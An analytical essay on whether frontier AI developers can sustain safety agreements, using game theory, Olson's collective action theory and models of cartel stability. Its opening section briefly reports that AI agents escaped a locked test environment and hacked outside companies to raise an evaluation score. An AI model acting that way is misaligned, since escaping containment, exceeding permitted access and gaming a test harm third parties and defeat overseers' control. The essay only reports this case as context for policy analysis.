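# Group size and the feasibility of safety agreements among frontier AI developers

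## Safety agreements and the developers who would make them

In a safety agreement, rival AI developers accept common limits, tests or duties to reduce the risks of AI. The developers that matter most are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose best models are at or near the highest capability available. The risks include criminals using a model to break into computer systems, and models acting in ways that their makers did not intend and cannot stop. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

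That summer more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing down alone. The basic case for an agreement is that a company that takes more care than its rivals bears the burden alone and may lose its place to them, while under an agreement the rivals share the burden. But the companies have to keep their word, and that may depend on how many of them there are. Economists who study price-fixing generally expect a handful of firms to manage it more easily than thirty. It is much less settled whether the same holds for safety agreements.

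Social scientists treat this as a collective action problem, in which the outcome depends on the efforts of many actors. A primer by de Neufville and Baum, summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, sorts proposed solutions to AI collective action problems into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned. A safety agreement is mainly self-organisation, though a government may host it, permit it or help enforce it.

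### What members give up

Safety agreements fall into three kinds, depending on whether a member gives up some of its secrecy, some of its freedom to set its own standards, or some of its speed.

Agreements to share safety information are the least burdensome for members. Members tell one another, or a common body, about accidents, dangerous capabilities and attacks on their systems. In the Paris Call of November 2026, a declaration by six governments and ten AI companies, the companies promised to provide early warnings, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported. A member can break such a promise by keeping quiet about an embarrassing incident while still reading the others' warnings.

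Common standards bar a member from testing less than its rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a body with such standards in the autumn of 2026. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, its proposed work included support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents and the accreditation of auditors. Standards require money, staff and usually some time.

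A pacing agreement limits how fast members develop or release more capable models, and a pause is the extreme case. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead discusses that statement in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) and thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry. A pause also requires the greatest sacrifice from members, because a developer that pauses can lose the lead on which its revenue depends.

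In practice, agreements mix these kinds. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and look for a remedy, and work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold set in advance. The scheme combines shared information (the notice), a common standard (the test and threshold) and pacing (the stop). It also comes in stronger and weaker versions. Each developer might decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure; each might sign a contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses; or the developers might bind themselves to one another directly.

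Standards and pacing agreements therefore differ partly in degree. If an agreement requires a test before any member releases a model, a two-day test hardly slows anyone, but a three-month test makes it a pacing agreement, even if the members call it something else.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of the difficulty. Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed to hold back, and each now decides in private whether to do so or to race. The figures below are invented and show how good each outcome is for each company, with A's figure first.

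| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back as well and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They began with the usual reasons companies make safe products: customers pay less for dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. They found all three weak in AI because buyers can't judge how safe a complex model is, developers struggle to measure it, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the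 product.

In a race where first place is worth more than second, and second more than third, a company can improve its expected place by moving money and staff from safety work to speed. The others' expected places get worse, so they have a reason to cut their own safety work. If they all do, each company ends up in about the same place as if all had been careful, but every system is more dangerous. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also gain from being early, have not cut safety in the same way. The explanation they found most plausible was that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

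They call the result a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each company believes it is in its own interest to defect, that is, to break the agreement while others keep it. Because their definition depends on what each company believes about the others, it is broader than the prisoner's dilemma and includes cases where distrust is the only obstacle.

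A little algebra separates the cases. Write *a* for A's payoff when both hold back, *b* when A alone holds back, *c* when A alone races and *d* when both race. Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will hold back. A then does better by holding back if

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

With the figures in the table, this becomes 3*p* > 4*p* + 1, which no probability satisfies. Even a developer that is certain its rival will show restraint still prefers 5 to 3.

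Suppose instead that joint restraint is worth 6 to each company, perhaps because an accident would ruin them both. The condition is then 6*p* > 4*p* + 1, and A holds back whenever it thinks B more likely than not to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together. In a stag hunt, evidence about a rival's conduct can change the outcome. Reducing the gain from racing while the other company holds back has the same effect. If *c* falls from 5 to 2 while the other figures stay as in the table, the threshold is again one half.

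If a joint race becomes more frightening, so that *d* is −1 while the rest of the table stays the same, the condition becomes 3*p* > 6*p* − 1. A then holds back only if it puts the chance of B's restraint *below* one third. Each company would rather be overtaken than take part in an all-out race, but would also prefer that the other give way. This is the game of chicken, in which more trust makes restraint less likely, as Askell and colleagues note. Fear of catastrophe is therefore not enough to bring about mutual restraint. The outcome depends largely on whether a developer that expects its rivals to race would rather race too. The employees' petition and the Axios report both assume that it would, which puts the companies back in the dilemma.

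Askell and colleagues used the inequality to identify five conditions that favour cooperation: trust that others will cooperate, a large gain from joint restraint, a small loss from being the only one to hold back, a small gain from being the only one to race, and a heavy loss when everybody races. Most proposals for sustaining a safety agreement try to strengthen one or more of these conditions.

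The argument is theoretical, and the paper is explicit about its assumptions. It requires at least a moderate advantage to being first, though the paper cites research suggesting that latecomers to a market often do better. It also treats restraint as all or nothing and assumes that each company can see what the other has done. According to the paper, modeling a single round makes the situation look worse than it is, because companies that interact repeatedly can reward and punish each other. A footnote adds that very rapid progress may make development more like a single-round game, a concern that is more relevant in 2026 than it was in 2019.

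A failure to slow down is not always evidence of a dilemma. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, called on all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that the companies did not pause because they were not confident that others would follow. That may be right, but the companies may simply have preferred to continue, in which case an agreement would have served no shared interest.

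In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues use a table with two companies. They list whether the problem changes with the number of AI developers among the questions for later work.

### Likeness to a cartel, and the difference

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. Each member would earn more by quietly selling extra while the others keep to their quotas, so cartel members face the same temptation as the developers in the table. Pacing agreements are especially similar to cartels because, as Felstead observes, rivals that pause together are agreeing to halt work on new products and keep them off the market. Research on how cartels form and fall apart is therefore some of the best evidence available on whether safety agreements could last.

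A safety agreement differs from a cartel in where the gain comes from. A cartel profits at its customers' expense, so the public is better off when it fails. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is a collective action problem for the firms but benefits their customers. A race to cut safety work is closer to pollution, because it hurts outsiders as well as the companies. An agreement that prevents such a race lowers the risk for everyone, including people who have never used an AI model.

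A developer that breaks a safety agreement exposes itself to some of the added danger, which a firm cheating on a price cartel does not, so it has one more reason to comply. But it bears only a small part of that danger, and it benefits from its rivals' caution whether or not it is cautious itself. It can therefore free ride, enjoying a shared benefit without helping to provide it.

An agreement can also serve both safety and its members' commercial interests. Even if its members sincerely want to improve safety, a pacing agreement might lower the risk of an accident while also sparing them an expensive race or shutting out newcomers. 李 reported that critics of the standards body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning feared it would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

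Askell and colleagues answered part of this worry by arguing that companies can stop competing over how little to spend on safety and still compete in research and development. This answer works well for agreements on shared information and common standards. It does not quite cover a pacing agreement, in which members agree to limit the speed of research and development itself.

### How many developers there are

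How many companies would have to join? Late in 2026 the answer ran from two to about ten, depending on the test.

A strict test of capability gives the shortest list of developers. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes a table, *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, with six scores for each leading model, including models from October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 comes first on all six. OpenAI's best model is 2 to 4 points behind it, Meta's is 3 to 10 behind, and the best from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, is 3 to 14 behind. xAI is 6 to 23 points behind, and Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek are 12 to 27 behind. A cut-off of four points on every score leaves only Anthropic and OpenAI. This is consistent with the view of the newsletter writer Alberto, who wrote in September 2026 that two American companies dominate progress at the frontier and that the rest would find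 it hard to catch up.

That result is fragile. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates models on professional work, Anthropic's best model scores 1,866, Meta's 1,857 and Moonshot's 1,856, with a margin of error of about 26 points either way, so the three are indistinguishable. No OpenAI model is in the top four. Google ranks low in the table of six scores partly because of timing. Its entry is a model from its lighter Flash line, and by late November Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting on Gemini 4 Neon, which the table does not include.

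Lists of companies that have acted together give other numbers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* names three companies behind the planned standards body. The law firm Fladgate, in its *AI Round-Up* (2026), counted four "leading AI labs" whose heads endorsed a slowdown in September. Six companies signed that month's White House accord, a voluntary text on internal controls and outside audits, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists ten companies for the Paris Call.

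| Test | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 points of the leader on all six scores | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Planning the joint standards body | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Head endorsed a slowdown, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI | 4 |
| Signed the White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 6 |
| Within 27 points of the leader on all six scores | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI, xAI | 8 |
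| Signed the Paris Call | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | 10 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI pass every test. The Paris list is the longest but perhaps the least useful for counting frontier rivals, because most of its signatories do not build the most capable models, and Google and Meta did not sign. Nvidia, which is on the accord's list, mainly makes chips. No Chinese company has joined any of the four joint efforts in the table.

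Meta ranks third on most of the six scores when each company is counted by its best model, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The developers willing to make an agreement are therefore not the same group as those who would need to join it.

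The relevant group is largest when it is defined by time, to include every developer within a few months of the frontier. Point scores convert only roughly into months, but a generous reading includes all eight developers in the fifth row of the table. Adding Xiaomi and Z.ai, the Chinese makers of the MiMo and GLM models, would bring the number to ten. Chinese developers matter a great deal here because they lead in open-weight models, however far those models lag behind the best closed ones. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from laboratories based in China.

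The list also changes quickly. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google...* reported that an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis index had those three companies within two points of one another at the top. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 points of one another in March 2026, on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, the best of the four would beat the weakest only about 53 times in 100. Neither Meta nor Moonshot was among the leaders on either list, so an agreement among the top four that March would have left out two companies that were close to the lead by October.

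A gap this small also makes defecting more tempting. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder among close front-runners, because a developer slightly behind can take the lead by cutting corners on safety, and the leader can lose its place by waiting. Having few members therefore helps an agreement less if they are all nearly level.

Counting firms gives a large firm and a small one the same weight. Economists often use the effective number of firms instead, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares, with shares expressed as fractions. Four equal firms give exactly 4. For five firms with illustrative shares of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 per cent, the squared shares add up to 0.295, so the effective number is about 3.4. This market is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal firms. If ten firms with 1 per cent each replaced the two smallest, the count would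 rise from five to thirteen, but the effective number would rise only from 3.39 to 3.44.

Weighting firms by market share often makes sense for a price cartel, since a firm with 1 per cent of the market can't affect the price much unless it can expand quickly. It works less well for a pacing agreement. A developer with few customers may still have a model close to the frontier, and one that gives its model away may have almost no share of revenue. The formula gives these developers almost no weight, although any one of them could release the capability that the others had agreed to hold back.

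## Why small groups provide shared benefits more easily

The number of developers matters only if it changes what they can do together. The best-known argument that it does comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people with a common interest may well not act on it, even when all of them are rational and agree on what would be good for the group. Social scientists had often assumed that they would. He was writing about collective goods, which are benefits that a group cannot withhold from any member once someone has provided them. A member who provides such a good bears the burden alone but shares the benefit with everyone else.

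### When one member will pay for all

Let *V* be the total value of the good to the group, *C* its cost and *F* the fraction of *V* that goes to one member. By Olson's rule, that member gains by paying for the good alone if

*F* × *V* > *C*, or *F* > *C*/*V*.

Suppose a library of tests for dangerous capabilities costs 3 and is worth 12 to the industry. *C*/*V* is one quarter, so a developer will pay for the library alone if it receives more than a quarter of the benefit. If three developers share the benefit equally, each receives 4 and would gain 1 by paying the full cost. With four, the payer breaks even. With five, each receives 2.4, so the payer loses 0.6. The library is still worth four times its cost to the industry, but no developer has a reason to pay for it alone.

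The result also depends on how equally the members share the benefit. If one developer out of ten receives half of it, that developer gets 6 for an outlay of 3 and will pay, no matter how many others share the rest.

Even a group that provides itself with some of a collective good usually provides too little. Suppose a more thorough library costs another 3 and adds 8 to the benefit. The industry would gain a net 5, but each of three equal developers would receive only 2.67, so none would pay for the extension. A developer with half the benefit would receive 4 and would buy it, so in this example ten unequal developers end up with a better library than three equal ones. In general, if *T* is the amount of the good, a member stops paying where *F* × d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*, but the group would do best to continue until d*V*/d*T* = d*C*/d*T*.

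The large developer pays the entire cost, now 6, for half the benefit, while the other nine share the other half for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he did not mean the word as a moral judgment. The large member has little bargaining power because it would lose more than anyone else if it stopped paying, which makes a threat to stop hard to believe. Olson thought this might explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations. Among AI developers, it would mean that the leaders pay for tests and tools that smaller companies use. Olson added that the large member may not pay for everything, because the more it spends, the more it values the money it has left.

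### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson expected large groups to do worse partly because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and partly because of the work of organising. Members have to find one another, agree what each will contribute and usually set up a body to run the scheme. The total work rises with the number of members, although the work per member may fall. If every pair of developers had to settle terms separately, three developers would need three negotiations and ten would need 45.

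A failure to contribute is also harder to notice in a large group. If one of three members stops paying, the other two will notice their larger bill and may stop as well, which gives the first a reason to keep paying. In a group of thousands, nobody notices, so nobody reacts. For Olson, noticeability depends on what members actually know about one another, so a group can help itself by publishing contributions, though he doubted it could do much more.

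He called a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain by providing the good alone. The three equal developers are a privileged group, and so is the group of ten in which one developer receives half the benefit. In an *intermediate* group, such as the five equal developers, no member would provide the good alone, but the group is small enough that each member can notice whether the others contribute. Such a group may get the good, but only with some coordination. A *latent* group is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to any other member. It will act only if there are selective incentives, meaning rewards only for contributors or penalties only for those who refuse to contribute.

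Olson was confident that latent groups would fail without such incentives, but frontier developers are not a latent group, whether there are two of them or ten. If they are an intermediate group, his theory leaves the outcome open and gives no number at which cooperation should break down.

Mancur Olson's evidence on small groups came largely from committees. He cited a study by John James, who found that in a large bank the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. This may show only that small committees decide faster, so it is weak evidence that members of small groups are more willing to contribute to a shared benefit.

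### Does the benefit have to be divided?

In the example, the library is worth 12 in total to the industry, no matter how many developers use it. That is an odd assumption, since one company's use of a test does not normally make it less useful to another.

Olson distinguished two kinds of collective good. An *exclusive* good is fixed in supply, so whatever a newcomer gets, the existing members lose. His main example is the high price that a cartel maintains, because only a limited number of units will sell at that price. An *inclusive* good expands with the group, as when an industry wins a change in the law that benefits every firm. The same firms may therefore want as few rivals as possible in the market but as many allies as possible when they lobby.

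The effect of group size can reverse depending on whether developers divide a benefit or each receive a fixed amount. The table compares a total benefit of 12 that developers split equally with a benefit worth 4 to each developer, however many there are. The measure costs 3 in both cases.

| Number of developers | Each one's benefit if they divide 12 | Each one's benefit if all enjoy it in full |
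|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 4 |

In the last column any developer would gain by paying alone, even in a group of ten.

Olson argued that larger groups fall further short of the ideal amount of a collective good and also provide less of it in absolute terms. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, used Olson's own framework to show that the second claim is not generally true. When a newcomer contributes to an inclusive good, the existing members receive some of it free. This makes them better off, and they usually cut their own contributions by less than the newcomer adds. Chamberlin called this the income effect. He contrasted it with a congestion effect, the loss to existing members when a newcomer uses up part of the benefit. He concluded that total provision rises with group size for inclusive goods and falls for exclusive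 ones. Olson's first claim can still hold, since the ideal amount also grows as more people benefit.

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988) that size clearly hurts a group only when the cost of a shared good rises in proportion to the number who share it. In one of their examples, university staff share computer terminals that cost $500 each. A department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50, so one terminal benefits each member of the smaller department ten times as much. By contrast, lobbying for a new law costs about the same whether one company benefits or a thousand.

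When the cost is fixed, a larger group is also more likely to include somebody willing to pay it. If each of *n* members is independently willing with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 per cent, that is 27 per cent for three developers and 65 per cent for ten. Oliver and Marwell also found that a large, varied group may need fewer contributors. Their example is a $125 software package for which the average user will give $5. If all users are alike, 25 must contribute. If their willingness to give varies moderately around $5, the 20 most generous are enough in a group of 100, and the 16 most generous are enough in a group of 10,000.

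The calculation assumes that somebody who is willing to pay does so. Suppose each developer would gain 4 from a measure that costs 3, and all decide at once without consulting. Each would rather that another paid. If they all pay with the same probability, they are in equilibrium when paying, which brings a certain gain of 1, is worth as much as waiting. This requires a one-in-four chance that somebody else will pay. The chance that anyone pays is then about 35 per cent with three developers and 27 per cent with ten. A larger group can therefore be less likely to get the benefit even when nobody has to divide it. An agreement that names the payer removes this difficulty, and Olson doubted that a privileged group would keep making the same mistake permanently.

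Empirical evidence also counts against a simple rule that small groups do better. Oliver and Marwell cite research in which the size of the student body was the only significant predictor of campus protests. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1991) reports experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people, whose results also contradicted the usual view of group size and free riding. Neither case is much like a safety agreement, though. A protest can succeed without most students, whereas a pacing agreement may fail because of one company.

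### Rising costs and competing groups

Many benefits are partly split among a group's members and partly enjoyed in full by each of them. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray modeled groups competing for such a prize in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). In their model, a group's chance of winning depends on its members' combined effort. A larger group can win more often even though each member does less, depending on how the prize is shared and how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome.

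Esteban and Ray measure this increase by the elasticity *a* × *v*″(*a*)/*v*′(*a*), where *v*(*a*) is the cost to a member of effort *a*. The elasticity is the percentage rise in the cost of one more unit of effort when effort rises by 1 per cent. They find that if it is at least 1, as it is when cost rises with the square of effort, larger groups are more effective however much of the prize members have to divide. If it is lower, larger groups are still more effective provided that a large enough part of the prize benefits every member in full. The part required shrinks towards zero as the elasticity approaches 1.

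Suppose a group doubles in size and each member's prize halves. If the elasticity is 2, each member cuts its effort only to about 71 per cent of the old level, so the group's total effort rises by about 41 per cent before rival groups respond. Esteban and Ray find that the larger group keeps an advantage after its rivals respond.

Additional effort is likely to become harder to contribute when members give time, since their hours are limited. A company's first few safety researchers may be easy to spare for a joint project, and the next few much harder. Contributing more money doesn't become harder in this way if a company can borrow all it wants at the same rate, and Esteban and Ray expect lobbies of the rich to be small and narrow for that reason. Their result applies most directly to developers lobbying against opponents of a bill, and less well to an agreement among developers who are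 competing with each other for first place.

### The smallest group that can act

The political theorist Russell Hardin thought that Olson had confused a group's size with its ability to act. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of graduate students' notes on his book *Collective Action* (1982), Hardin's test was *k*, the size of the smallest subgroup whose members would gain by providing the good without help from anyone else. A group is privileged if *k* is 1, however many members it has.

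In the first example, *k* is the smallest number of developers whose combined benefit exceeds 3. If five developers divide a benefit of 12 equally, *k* is 2, since two of them can contribute 1.5 each and receive 2.4 each. With ten developers *k* rises to 3, and with a hundred it rises to 26. But if one of the ten receives half the benefit, *k* is 1. If each developer instead receives a benefit of 2 regardless of group size, *k* stays at 2. Olson's rule that smaller groups do better therefore holds when equal members divide a fixed benefit, because *k* then grows with the group.

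A subgroup of this size still has to form. Five equal developers can form ten different pairs, and each developer would rather be one of the three outside the pair that pays. Once a pair has formed, however, neither member can leave without ending the project. If one withdraws, the other would have to spend 3 to receive 2.4, so it stops as well and both lose their net gain of 0.9. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century about two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow. Each knows that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part.

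Those who contribute to a shared benefit have little power over those who do not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Hardin points out that contributors cannot punish free riders by ceasing to provide the good without harming themselves. Free riders can therefore keep benefiting even when everyone resents their doing so.

### What developers gain from a safety agreement

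A lower risk of catastrophe is an inclusive good by Olson's test, since one developer's protection takes nothing from another's. Public trust is partly inclusive. An accident at one company may turn customers and legislators against all of them, so each developer gains when the others are careful. But trust is also partly exclusive, because a developer with a reputation for being safer than its rivals wins customers from them. Lighter regulation would help every developer it covered, though a company with large sales would probably gain more than a small one. If a government favoured only a few approved developers, each would have a reason to keep the list short.

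A safety agreement is likely to yield some benefits that every developer enjoys in full and others that are divided among them. Suppose a measure costs 3 and gives each developer 2 in reduced risk, plus an equal share of 6 in trust and political goodwill. Each developer receives 4 in a group of three, 3.2 in a group of five and 2.6 in a group of ten. One developer will therefore bear the cost alone in a group of five, but two would have to share it in a group of ten. In this example *k*, the number of developers needed to share the cost, never rises above 2, however large the group becomes.

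These sums count only what developers gain. If a measure costs 15 and is worth 12 to the industry, no group of developers will gain by paying for it, no matter how many developers there are or how much the measure is worth to the public.

The examples also assume that developers can buy safety, which is reasonable for a test library or a system for sharing warnings. Agreements on these could be open to many members. Under a pacing agreement, however, one developer's restraint does little to lower the risk if others can release the same capability a few weeks later. The smallest sufficient subgroup must then include every developer close enough to do so, which could mean anywhere from two companies to about ten.

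When an agreement needs every member, each can hold out for better terms. Olson expected this in cartels, which usually need every firm in the market because an outsider can take the sales that members give up. A pacing agreement has the same weakness to the extent that customers move to whichever developer has the best model. Its main benefit is inclusive, meaning that one developer's share doesn't reduce another's, but developers still compete for customers, and a member may lose some by holding back.

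The older argument about price-fixing is therefore still relevant. In *The Back of the Invisible Hand*, the opening chapter of *Collective Action*, Hardin quotes Adam Smith's comparison of a town with two grocers and a town with twenty. Smith thought twenty grocers were much less likely than two to combine to raise prices. The two grocers also face each other every day, so each can respond to what the other did the day before.

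## How the number of rivals changes the temptation to defect

Adam Smith's two grocers can keep their prices up without a court. A grocer who expects a price cut to start a price war weighs one day of higher profit against many days of lower profit, and may well leave his price alone. Game theorists call this a repeated game, because the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to each other's past choices. AI developers that release new models every few months are in a similar position.

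A safety agreement enforces itself if every member expects to gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. That depends on how much members value later profits. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit of profit received a period later. A period is the time rivals need to respond to a defection. If firms can borrow and lend at an interest rate of *R* per period, δ is 1/(1 + *R*), so a rate of 25 per cent gives 0.8. Any chance that the game will end before the next period lowers δ further. The critical discount factor is the lowest δ at which keeping the agreement is more profitable for every member than defecting. A lower critical discount factor makes the agreement easier to keep.

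### Price competition

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives this threshold for *n* firms that sell the same product and have the same costs. Let π be the total profit they earn in each period while they keep the price up, so each receives π/*n*. If any firm cuts its price, cooperation ends for good, competition drives the price down to cost, and nobody makes a profit. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. Milder punishments exist, but this one gives the simplest formula.

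A firm that keeps to the agreement receives

π/*n* + δπ/*n* + δ²π/*n* + … = π/(*n*(1 − δ)).

A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes every customer. It earns π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if π/(*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which is the same as

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

An extra firm makes the agreement harder to sustain because each member's share is smaller, so it gains more by taking the rest and loses less when cooperation ends. The highest interest rate at which the agreement holds is 1/(*n* − 1) per period, which is 100 per cent for two firms, 50 per cent for three and about 11 per cent for ten.

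Even the last of these rates is high if a period is short. The largest group that can keep the agreement has 1/(1 − δ) members, where δ is the discount factor. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent a quarter, 41 firms could keep it if they responded to a price cut within a quarter. So the number of firms is not much of an obstacle as long as the firms are patient, respond quickly and expect the market to continue.

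### Quantity competition

Price competition is an extreme case, because one small cut wins the whole market. In the other standard model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls in a straight line as total output rises. Choose units so that the profit on each item is 1 minus total output. Three profits then matter for each firm:

- *C*, when all hold back and together produce 1/2, is 1/(4*n*).
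- *D*, when one firm defects for a period while the others hold back, is (*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²) for the defector.
- *N*, when cooperation has ended and each firm produces what suits it best, is 1/(*n* + 1)².

Defection brings a single gain of *D* − *C* and then a loss of *C* − *N* in every later period. It doesn't pay if δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*), which works out as

δ ≥ (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

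The table also shows how many times a defector multiplies its own profit in the period when it defects.

| Firms | Critical δ, price competition | Defector's profit multiplied by | Critical δ, quantity competition | Defector's profit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.61 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.64 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.75 | 3.03 |

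The number of firms matters much less under quantity competition because a defector adds to its sales without taking over the market. A defector among ten firms triples its profit, whereas under price competition it would earn ten times as much. The punishment also gets heavier as the group grows, which offsets part of the stronger temptation. A return to open competition costs each of two firms only 11 per cent of its profit but costs each of ten firms 67 per cent. Because their punishment is so light, two firms need slightly more patience under quantity competition than under price competition.

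*Application*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on implicit cartels, shows that in the quantity model the threshold for δ still rises towards 1 as the number of firms grows, but that firms too impatient for full restraint can keep to a looser limit. For example, ten firms with a δ of 0.60 are well below the 0.75 needed for full restraint. By the equation in the notes, they could still hold total output to about 0.64, compared with 0.50 under full restraint and 0.91 under open competition, and earn 92 per cent of the full cartel profit. In the price model, firms below the threshold can't sustain any restraint. If a pacing agreement is more like the quantity model, a large group may have to accept a weaker limit, but it need not abandon restraint altogether.

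The number of firms affects these thresholds only through what each firm stands to gain or lose. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2022), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, measure those incentives with the Friedman index, (*C* − *N*)/(*D* − *C*). In the standard quantity model, the index is 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four. In other markets they designed, a firm's profit depends on the average output of its rivals instead of their total output. The index there is 0.64 with two, three or four firms, so the critical discount factor doesn't change with the number of firms.

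Some models of AI races also limit how much additional rivals increase the temptation to defect. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams divide a fixed benefit in each round in proportion to their speed. If a team that skips safety precautions moves 1.5 times as fast as the others, its share rises by 20% in a group of two and by 43% in a group of ten, but never by more than 50%.

Frontier AI probably lies between these cases. A developer that is short of computing power can't serve all its rivals' customers, however good its new model is, and some customers are slow to switch. The price-competition case fits better if a new capability is so valuable that nearly everyone wants it at once and the developer can serve them all.

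### When a defector endangers itself

A defector's own exposure to the danger it creates lowers the threshold. Let *h* be the harm a defector expects to suffer, as a share of one period's industry profit. In the price model, a defector then gains π(1 − *h*) instead of π, and the threshold becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(*n*(1 − *h*)).

With *h* at 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.52 for three developers and from 0.90 to 0.86 for ten. This is equivalent to reducing the group from *n* members to *n*(1 − *h*), so ten developers need as much patience as seven ordinary cartel members. Once *h* reaches 1 − 1/*n*, a developer gains nothing by defecting, even for one period. The expected harm must then be at least half the industry's profit with two developers and nine tenths with ten.

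The formula assumes that the developers are alike and that a defector takes the whole market for one period. The others then see the defection without error or further delay and race forever, which leaves nobody a profit. It also assumes that harm occurs only once, in the period of the defection, and that members who keep the agreement are safe. Harm to the public doesn't enter the calculation unless the defector has to pay for it.

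The assumption that *h* stays the same as the group grows also matters. A harm of 0.3 is 90 per cent of one period's profit for a member of a group of three, but three periods' profit for a member of a group of ten. If an accident instead costs a developer 90 per cent of its own profit for one period, whatever the size of the group, three developers still need a δ of 0.52, but ten need 0.89, almost as much as an ordinary cartel. On that assumption, fear of an accident does very little to hold a large group together.

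The threat to race must also be believable. If a race is dangerous enough, developers may prefer not to start one even after a rival has defected. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this with a model of two firms that can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. While the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

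Their result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the changing risk the firms actually face. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit falls with its rival's capability. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can sustain a race but not permanent pacing. Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain either. Above (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain pacing but not an endless race, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

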